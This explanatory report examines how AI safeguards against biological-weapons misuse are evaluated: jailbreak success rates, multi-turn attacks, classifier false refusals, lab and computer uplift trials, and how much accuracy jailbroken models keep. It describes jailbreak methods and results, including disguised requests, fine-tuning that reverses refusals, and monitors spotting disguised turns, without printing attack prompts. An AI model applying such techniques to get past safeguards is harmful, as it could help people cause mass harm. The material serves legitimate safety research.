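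In an automated test, the first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power required by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues report that the second generation refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The complete system used about a fortieth of the computing power that their most compute-intensive classifier would have needed to screen everything.

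Human testers also found serious weaknesses in the new system less often, so it seems to be better on all three counts. But these are the company's own measurements, and the 4.4% is the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks that got through, not an attacker's chance of success. Someone who adapts to the classifier may do much better, as the retests by Nasr and colleagues showed for other defences.

**Example – Small error rates on a large service (invented traffic)**

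If a service handles a million exchanges a day and ten of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless exchanges will block about 3,800 of them every day. At a rate of 0.05%, it will block about 500.

Even if the better classifier catches all ten real attempts, it blocks 50 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. If the developer closed accounts after a single block, nearly all the people it banned would be innocent, and some might be public-health researchers. The developer needs other evidence before closing an account, such as repeated blocks on the same account.

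A block rate can also measure defense against a single known attack. According to the security company F5, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on Claude Fable 5 that lasted 18 days, until 30 June 2026, after someone found a jailbreak that Anthropic described as narrow. The concern was apparently cyberattacks, not biology. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. That figure covers only the reported technique, while FAR.AI's test, about two weeks later, gives broader evidence about the repaired model.

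### Why headline rates disagree

A success rate can change by tens of percentage points with any one of these factors: the choice of requests, the grader, the number of turns, or which parts of the system are tested.

**Example – One model, four success rates (invented figures)**

A tester tries one jailbreak on 50 requests about biological weapons and 50 about fraud. The model answers five of the biology requests and 40 of the fraud requests, so the attack success rate is 45% overall but 10% for biology.

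A biologist reads the five answers and finds that only two contain specific instructions, which lowers the biology rate to 4%. The tester then allows five attempts at each biology request and counts the request as answered if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the rate rises to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The model's safeguards are the same in all four cases.

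#### The number of turns

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), two researchers at Cisco, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They argue that a success rate from single messages "may be an insufficient basis for safety and security decisions".

According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits with single messages to nearly 25% in conversations. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Anthropic's models did best on single messages, also with rates in the low single digits, but their rates reached between 11% and 16% in conversations.

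Amazon's Nova 2 Lite showed the opposite pattern. Attacks succeeded 34.1% of the time in single messages and 7.9% in conversations, the lowest conversation rate of all 15 models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It ranks well behind Anthropic's models on single messages but slightly ahead of them in conversations, so a low rate on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

Small differences between models in the conversation test may be due to chance. Cisco used 30,090 single messages but only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model on average. If 12 of 97 independent conversations succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 20%. That range includes the success rates of all of Anthropic's models and Nova 2 Lite.

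#### The settings and the requests

The highest conversation rate in Cisco's test was 88.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, which Help Net Security notes was the default. The rate fell to 43.5% with reasoning on, so a result that gives only the model's name can be misleading. The researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation that reported such a difference.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it matters just as much whether the test includes the classifiers. A refusal rate measured without them is useful to the developer, but it does not measure how often the product that customers use refuses.

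Cisco's 88.3% also covers many kinds of harmful request, sorted by the company's own scheme, so it is not a success rate for biological weapons. But the headline of Constantin's article on a later Cisco test puts "Attack success rates hit 88%" directly after a statement about bioweapon queries. The number matches the highest rate in the May test, so the headline probably combines the two tests.

The later test, from July 2026, did concern biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Cisco's researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This shows that the safeguards on all three could fail, but the article doesn't give a success rate or say whether one method worked on most requests. Its description could fit a model that fails once in 200 conversations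 or one that fails in half of them.

This also explains how Claude could fail Cisco's July test in the same month that Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test. FAR.AI was looking for a jailbreak that worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain, so one dangerous answer in a conversation that someone had steered by hand would not have counted.

#### What counts as a dangerous answer

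On 29 September 2026 the BBC reported that two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, had told researchers how to make biological weapons. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had found in July that it could bypass the models' restrictions. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that the researchers did not establish whether the information would work. Moonshot said it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard.

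The finding is good evidence that the models' refusals were weak, since Mindgard said the jailbroken models offered further ideas without being asked. But it does little to show that their answers would help someone build a weapon, because a compliant answer may still be wrong.

FAR.AI's much larger test has a similar limitation. Its grader checks whether an answer is specific and relevant, and compares it with a list of the harmful content that a full answer should contain. The researchers built those lists from another model's answers, so a mistake that both models make could count as a success. They did not assess accuracy directly, and it would take a separate test to find out whether a jailbreak makes a model's answers less accurate.

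#### Harmless requests

Some benchmarks also measure how often a model refuses questions that it should answer. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains 1,010 harmful prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar subject. Several language models judge each answer against criteria written for that prompt. The benchmark gives each tested model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusals of harmless prompts.

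The second score detects excessive refusals, which a jailbreak test would miss. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to a biologist. FAR.AI did not include such a measure in its ranking, so its results cannot show whether the two most resistant models also refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic's continuing blocks on legitimate virology suggest that stronger safeguards do cause some false refusals.

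*Fortress* covers weapons, political violence and crime, so a model's overall score may be a poor measure of how it handles biology prompts. About half of the prompts are public, and a developer could train a model to refuse them, deliberately or by accident. Scale AI keeps the rest private for this reason.

*BioTIER*, which covers only biology, is more useful to a developer deciding where to draw the line between hazardous knowledge and ordinary research. It does not replace an attack test, because a model that correctly refuses questions asked plainly may still answer them under a jailbreak.

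### Newer models and the interests of testers

Results go out of date quickly because each score applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards. All four companies in FAR.AI's test have since released newer models, and FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release.

In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests that covers newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure. The article gives no rates, so the size of the problem is unclear.

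Cisco, Mindgard, F5 and Gray Swan all sell security products or services, and Scale AI sells data and evaluation to AI developers. A company that sells protection benefits when customers believe models are easy to break. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the number of requests, the grader's error rate, and the failures as well as the successes. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, although it developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker.

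FAR.AI is a nonprofit and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, so neither shares security vendors' commercial interest in high success rates. But FAR.AI wants developers to adopt its standard, and the institute depends on companies' cooperation for some of its testing. Developers benefit from low success rates, which help them sell their models.

Outsiders can check only some of these results. Timm and colleagues published their grader's errors and their cost calculations, but removed details that would help an attacker. Governments, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

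## How is help to a person measured, and what has been found?

An answer to a harmful request helps someone only if it is correct and the person can act on it. To measure this, researchers give models exam-style questions, grade the long instructions that models write, and run trials in which some people work with a model and others work without one. Trials come closest to real use, but they are slow and expensive, so most of the published evidence comes from benchmarks.

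### What the benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. One example is GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023 to test general scientific ability with difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject answered about 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly with unrestricted web access. The questions aren't about weapons, so a high score shows only that a model can handle advanced science.

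WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, comes closer to testing hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues (2024) wrote its multiple-choice questions about material closely related to, or leading up to, dangerous work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also meant it to test unlearning, which is training intended to remove knowledge from a model.

Both benchmarks mainly test what a model knows. Laboratory work also depends on finding out why an experiment failed, and the Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model does this for complex virology procedures. LAB-Bench covers a broader range of research work, including finding facts in the literature, reading figures and handling DNA sequences. Its ProtocolQA section tests how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures.

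Virologists averaged only 22.2% on the virology test, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The score is low partly because each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Someone with an 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a six-statement question right only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), if the errors were independent. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

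Even so, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Multiple-choice questions probably make models look more capable than they are. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions with open ones and made the tasks more realistic, for example by having models find or open the relevant documents themselves. Accuracy dropped in every type of task, by 26% to 46% depending on the model.

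*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tasks that combine biology with software, because good answers to single questions don't show that a model can complete a longer task. The leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a laboratory, a model also wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot that assembled DNA. These results leave out any task that a model refused.

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. A new model's average score may therefore barely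 change even if the model has become more dangerous.

### Why most questions are harmless

A published set of questions and correct answers about making weapons would itself be hazardous. Benchmark writers also need to verify their answers, and they can't test a weapons procedure by following it. Ordinary virology and chemistry require many of the same skills, and answers in those fields can be checked against published experiments.

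A score on harmless questions predicts dangerous ability only if the skill carries over to dangerous ones. It is also a poor test of a model's safeguards, because a model may answer the harmless version of a question and refuse the dangerous one.

### Grading long answers

A set of instructions is much harder to grade than a multiple-choice question, because one wrong step can ruin the result. Graders often use a keyword rubric, which lists technical details that a good answer should contain, and count how many appear.

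**Example – A rubric for bread (invented)**

A rubric for bread recipes gives one point each for mentioning flour, yeast, kneading, rising time and oven temperature. One cook writes a sound recipe but forgets the temperature, and scores four. Another mentions all five but puts the dough in the oven before it has risen, and scores five even though the bread comes out dense and hard.

A baker who compared both recipes with a third, stage by stage, would notice the mistake, even if the third recipe had its own faults.

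*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) compares keyword rubrics with a method that scores answers against reference answers. A language model first divides a chemistry task into three or four smaller goals, then judges how well an answer handles each goal compared with several reference answers. The differences are averaged into a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The reference answers come from other models and need not be correct, because they serve only as a fixed point of comparison.

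The researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers to see whether the scores would fall. The comparison method detected 50.9% of the mistakes, while the rubrics, which count keywords, detected 10.5%. The researchers also asked chemical weapons specialists to choose the more effective answer in 120 pairs. The comparison method matched the specialists' choices 88% of the time. The rubrics matched them 75% of the time, only slightly more often than choosing the longer answer did (72%).

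A third check used published procedures, vetted by expert chemists, for making harmless chemicals. These contained only about 40% of the rubrics' keywords, the same share as a weak model's answers, while a strong model's answers contained 82%. This is probably because the researchers had built the rubrics from a strong model's answers, so answers similar to those scored higher. Under the comparison method, the published procedures scored highest, at 4.6, followed by the strong model at 2.6 and the weak one at 0.8.

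Even the better method missed about half of the planted mistakes, and the judging model sometimes reports faults that don't exist. The specialists covered only four tasks, all in chemistry. Still, the results are a reason to distrust any success rate based on a checklist, as FAR.AI's partly is.

### Measuring how much of a gap closes

Scores from such a grader mean little by themselves, so researchers often express an improvement as a share of the distance between a weak model and a strong one:

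gap recovered = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

"Weak" is the weak model's original score, "tuned" is its score after the intervention, and "strong" is the more capable model's score. Kaunismaa and colleagues use the formula to measure what a weak model gains from training on a guarded model's harmless answers. They also keep the answers to a similar length, since a model could otherwise raise its score by writing more.

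**Example – Two tasks, two averages (invented scores)**

On one task the weak model scores 1.0, the strong model 4.0 and the tuned model 2.2. The gap recovered is (2.2 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 40%.

On another task, the weak model already scores 3.5, the strong model again scores 4.0, and the tuned model also scores 4.0. The tuned model has recovered 100% of the gap, although the score rose by only half a point. Averaging the percentages for the two tasks gives 70%, but averaging the scores first and then applying the formula gives 49%.

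A percentage of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without the scores behind it. It also depends on which strong model the tester chose for comparison, so a person who recovers the whole gap may still have only a mediocre model if the comparison model was mediocre.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

Early trials found that AI models gave people little help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight and statistically insignificant gain over using the internet alone. In a RAND exercise, teams produced attack plans of about the same quality with and without a model. Both studies tested only work on paper.

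Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results of Active Site's laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measures the help available to someone who has already got past them.

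Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and chose materials that could not cause an outbreak. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a stock list that included useless ones, and try again when they failed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

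In the group with AI models, four people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and forecasters in a companion study expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

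The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis devised after the trial. They estimated that using a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Values below 1 would mean that models reduce the chance of success. An analysis devised after a trial is weaker evidence than a planned one, because researchers can unintentionally settle on a version that shows an effect. In this case, several other versions gave similar pooled estimates.

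Other results also suggested a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

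Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with access to models rated the models' usefulness lower at the end than near the start. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture, unlike in the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

One explanation for these results is that text cannot teach manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the model group's transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice also contributed. They examined the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which a model can do entirely on a computer.

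The original analysis counted 56 participants as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them completed the task, which would put the success rate at the bench at about 21%. But many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench was about 41%.

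Many people would still have failed with better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that society should not rely on inexperience for protection, and that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a technique that people usually learn from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole core sequence, even though participants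 did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

### A trial on computers

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a trial with no laboratory work. They gave novices questions and tasks from eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one long task each, either with models or without.

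Novices with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those with only the internet, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups.

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
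| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from *ABC-Bench* | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

In the long virology task, the models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right information, which matters much more when the information is obscure than when someone already has it. An omission in the participants' instructions makes the virology result less certain.

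On the virology test, novices with models also beat the experts' 22.2%. However, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts. On a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored higher, 32.5% to 25.3%.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices. Some participants evidently asked poor questions or rejected correct answers, so practice might help people get more from the same models.

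### Why the trials disagree

The difference probably comes mainly from what participants had to do with an answer. A novice can score the point on a computer-based question by copying a correct answer, but in the laboratory the same answer is only the start of several days' work, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. The age of the models cannot explain the difference, because both trials used models from about the same period.

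The written questions were also easier to put to a model than a problem in the laboratory. Experts had written them with the relevant facts and the correct technical terms, so a participant could paste one into a model. A novice with a dish of dying cells must first work out what to describe. About 40% of the laboratory participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture.

The two main figures are also on different scales. The 1.4 is a ratio of chances of success, while the 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so the gap between the trials looks wider than it is. For assessing risk, the computer trial is better evidence about planning and design, and the laboratory trial about making something.

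### What participants reported about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with access to models reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The detailed results show only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph of comments in response to questions about when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating. None of the questions mentioned safeguards. Software, including language models, then sorted the comments, and participants who did not mention safeguards were counted as having had no difficulty.

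The sorting was not very reliable either. It recorded 24.7% of participants with models as mentioning a model's refusal, but also 22.1% of those without, who had no model that could refuse. It is also unclear what the 89.6% is a percentage of, since it matches 69 people out of 77 and the study had only 57 participants.

The safeguards of 2025 probably let most of these questions through, but many of the questions resembled ordinary research, and a model may have been right to answer them. When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of it. The comments therefore can't show how the safeguards would handle an explicit request for help with a weapon.

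### The age of the models

A fair objection to the laboratory trial is that it tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

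This evidence comes from giving newer models old problems, so it shows better advice but doesn't yet show better laboratory work. The estimate of 1.4 measures the effect of one generation of models, used by people with four hours' training in using them. It offers little reassurance about current models, but it doesn't show that they give large uplift either.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a larger, fivefold uplift. This is a collective judgement in a field with very few past cases to learn from.

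### How developers turn evidence into thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human involvement.

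Anthropic's levels are CB-1, for weapons that already exist, and CB-2, for novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found several weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as High.

Trials with novices are relevant mainly to the lower level, and no published trial shows that a model can help a beginner through every step of making a weapon. Developers apply the stronger safeguards anyway. This is reasonable, because a trial that would miss a doubling of the odds almost two times in three cannot rule out dangerous uplift, and an attack could happen before anyone has proof.

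Novice trials reveal little about the higher level, which concerns what experts could do that they couldn't before. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had experts work with the model for up to 16 hours on demanding projects, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. In results quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants on the virus project said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

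No project has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give, because the time savings are estimates and the participants' statements are opinions, but it involves a much newer model and more skilled people.

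thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without that, an outsider cannot tell how close the model came, and a company under commercial pressure could keep finding reasons to wait. The line itself has also moved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so decisions made before and after that date may not be comparable.

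A model's level affects who can use it and for what. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. In the widely available Fable, classifiers block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Organisations that want to use Mythos for biology must apply through a verification programme. Anthropic says that in early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, without weakening the safeguards.

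## Do jailbroken answers keep the model's full ability?

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. A model that has to decipher a disguised request, or play a role while it works on a hard problem, may make mistakes it would otherwise avoid. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. If the loss were large and consistent, it would give developers some protection even after their safeguards had failed.

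### A test with known answers

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported the first systematic measurement of how jailbreaks affect the quality of a model's answers. Two problems had made this hard to measure. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even an expert who recognizes a bad answer can't tell from it whether the jailbreak made it worse or the model never knew a better one.

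The researchers avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with answers that are easy to check. They first tested each model on 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP and 1,000 school maths problems. Then they made the models refuse those subjects, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals, and applied eight jailbreaks. They could check the jailbroken answers against the answer key and compare the scores with those from before the models were made to refuse.

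Some methods got around the new refusals with almost no loss of accuracy, including fine-tuning that reversed them, so training the models to refuse had not removed their knowledge. The models also did about as well as before on unrelated subjects.

Another version of the test used refusals that a developer had trained into its model. The researchers reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, without changing the numbers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about 93% of them. Strange wording alone can lower a model's accuracy, so they also reworded the problems to mention unicorns and magic potions, and used the model's accuracy on those as the baseline.

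Accuracy losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The largest were in maths, with jailbreaks that heavily reworded the request. On the problems about bombs and drugs, some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. How often a jailbreak worked did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already seen signs of this. They tested 37 jailbreaks on harmless exam questions, and on harmful requests to a model that doesn't refuse. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower answer quality the most. However, someone who could pick the best of the 37 for each of 313 harmful requests would have got answers with nearly full marks from all three ordinary models they tested. Their grader scored how specific and convincing an answer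 was, which is easier to judge than whether it was correct.

### What the formula counts

Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

They calculate jailbroken accuracy only from the questions the model answers, which keeps answer quality separate from the attack success rate.

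**Example – Two jailbreaks, 100 questions (invented figures)**

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before it is trained to refuse them, and a tester then tries two jailbreaks on the trained model. With the first, the model answers 90 questions and gets 45 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 50%, so the jailbreak tax, the share of the original accuracy that is lost, is (80 − 50) / 80, or 37.5%. With the second, the model answers only 20 questions but gets 16 right, so its accuracy is 80% and the tax is zero.

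The first jailbreak yields almost three times as many correct answers, but it also yields 45 wrong ones, and a novice may have no way to tell them apart. An expert might spot many of the mistakes, so the same loss of accuracy can matter much less to them.

The formula can understate the loss if a jailbreak works mainly on the easier questions, because the model is then answering an easier set than the one used for its original score.

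### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that more capable models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. They compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and most of the jailbreaks reduced the largest model's accuracy about as much as the smallest's. A study of newer models a year later found that more capable models did lose less accuracy.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, including government specialists and people who reported weaknesses to the company for a reward. The study used five sets of multiple-choice questions: the hardest part of GPQA, the biology part of WMDP, the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, and two sections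 of LAB-Bench, on laboratory procedures and DNA cloning.

The table gives averages over the five sets, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report. The last column is the average of the five relative losses, so it differs slightly from a loss calculated from the first two columns.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
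| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The loss in accuracy fell from 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. The strongest automated attack in the study barely reduced accuracy on these questions.

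The 7.7% average loss depends heavily on the DNA cloning questions, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of about 25%. The other four sets had an average loss of about 3.5%, with no loss on the questions about laboratory procedures. The cloning scores are consistent with a set of just 33 questions, which would make each question worth about three percentage points.

The jailbreak tax can rise even when the jailbroken model becomes more capable. In the same set, maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's cloning score from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak and from 62.7% to 73.2% with one. The tax, measured as the relative loss in score, grew from about 17% to 25%. A developer who looked only at the tax might wrongly conclude that the longer reasoning had made the model safer to release.

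Stronger models lose less accuracy partly because they are better at reading disguised text. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request, and a weak model may not understand the question. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between reading the disguised text correctly and answering correctly. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more.

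This probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Few of the eight jailbreaks Nikolić and colleagues used hid the question in a form that a stronger model would be better at reading. Some reworded it so heavily that they could have lost details, which a stronger model would be no better at recovering. The models in their study also differed less in ability, with original scores on the biology questions ranging only from 69.5% to 82.8%.

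The studies also calculate accuracy differently. Zhu and colleagues included questions the model failed to answer, which can increase the measured loss of accuracy. But they also asked the questions in ten different ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which reduces the measured loss.

### Recall and reasoning

Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning. On average across the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP biology. They estimated how much reasoning each set requires by comparing the models' scores when answering immediately with their best scores without a jailbreak. The difference was about 25 points on GPQA and one point on WMDP.

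The other sets fit this pattern less well. The cloning questions require less reasoning than GPQA by this measure, but the average loss on them was larger (about 25%). The questions on laboratory procedures require more reasoning than WMDP, but the loss on them was slightly smaller. The sets also differ in subject and length, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss did not increase steadily as maths problems got harder, from school exercises to the hardest level of a set of competition problems.

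A jailbreak should therefore reduce a strong model's ability to recall facts only slightly. It may reduce the model's ability to work out why a procedure failed by more, but five sets of questions are too few to say how much.

### Allowing for guesses

Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A relative loss counts those correct guesses as ability, so it understates how much ability the model has lost.

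**Example – The same fall, measured twice (invented scores)**

A model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 74% under a jailbreak, a relative loss of 7.5% (6/80). Guessing would score 25%, so the model was originally 55 points above chance and lost about 11% of that margin (6/55).

Correcting for guessing matters most when accuracy is close to chance. Haiku 4.5's accuracy on GPQA fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a relative loss of about 39%, but it lost about 64% of its margin over guessing. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the correction raises the GPQA loss only from 5.5% to 7.6%. The stronger model's advantage is therefore larger after the correction.

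Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks that had got past Anthropic's older classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, which is only about seven points better than guessing. This did not reassure them, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that attackers could probably find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

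### Longer tasks

A small loss on each step can become a large loss over a whole task. Suppose a task needs ten correct decisions in a row, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each one right from 80% to 74%, a relative loss of 7.5%. If the decisions are independent, the chance of completing the task falls from about 10.7% (0.8¹⁰) to 4.9% (0.74¹⁰), a relative loss of 54%. A model that checks its work would lose less, because it could correct some of its mistakes.

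Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this kind on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6. The model attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks and could search the web, use other tools and delegate parts of the work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks adapted to these tasks lowered that score by an average of 40% in relative terms. The same model's relative loss on the multiple-choice questions was 8% to 15%.

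The 40% average loss could be too low or too high. When a jailbreak required the model to disguise its work, the model slipped back into ordinary text in about a quarter to three quarters of its turns, depending on the jailbreak. A monitor could have noticed those turns, and staying disguised throughout might have reduced accuracy further. On the other hand, the researchers tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks, and a more skilled attacker might find one that reduces accuracy less. Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular attacker would lose.

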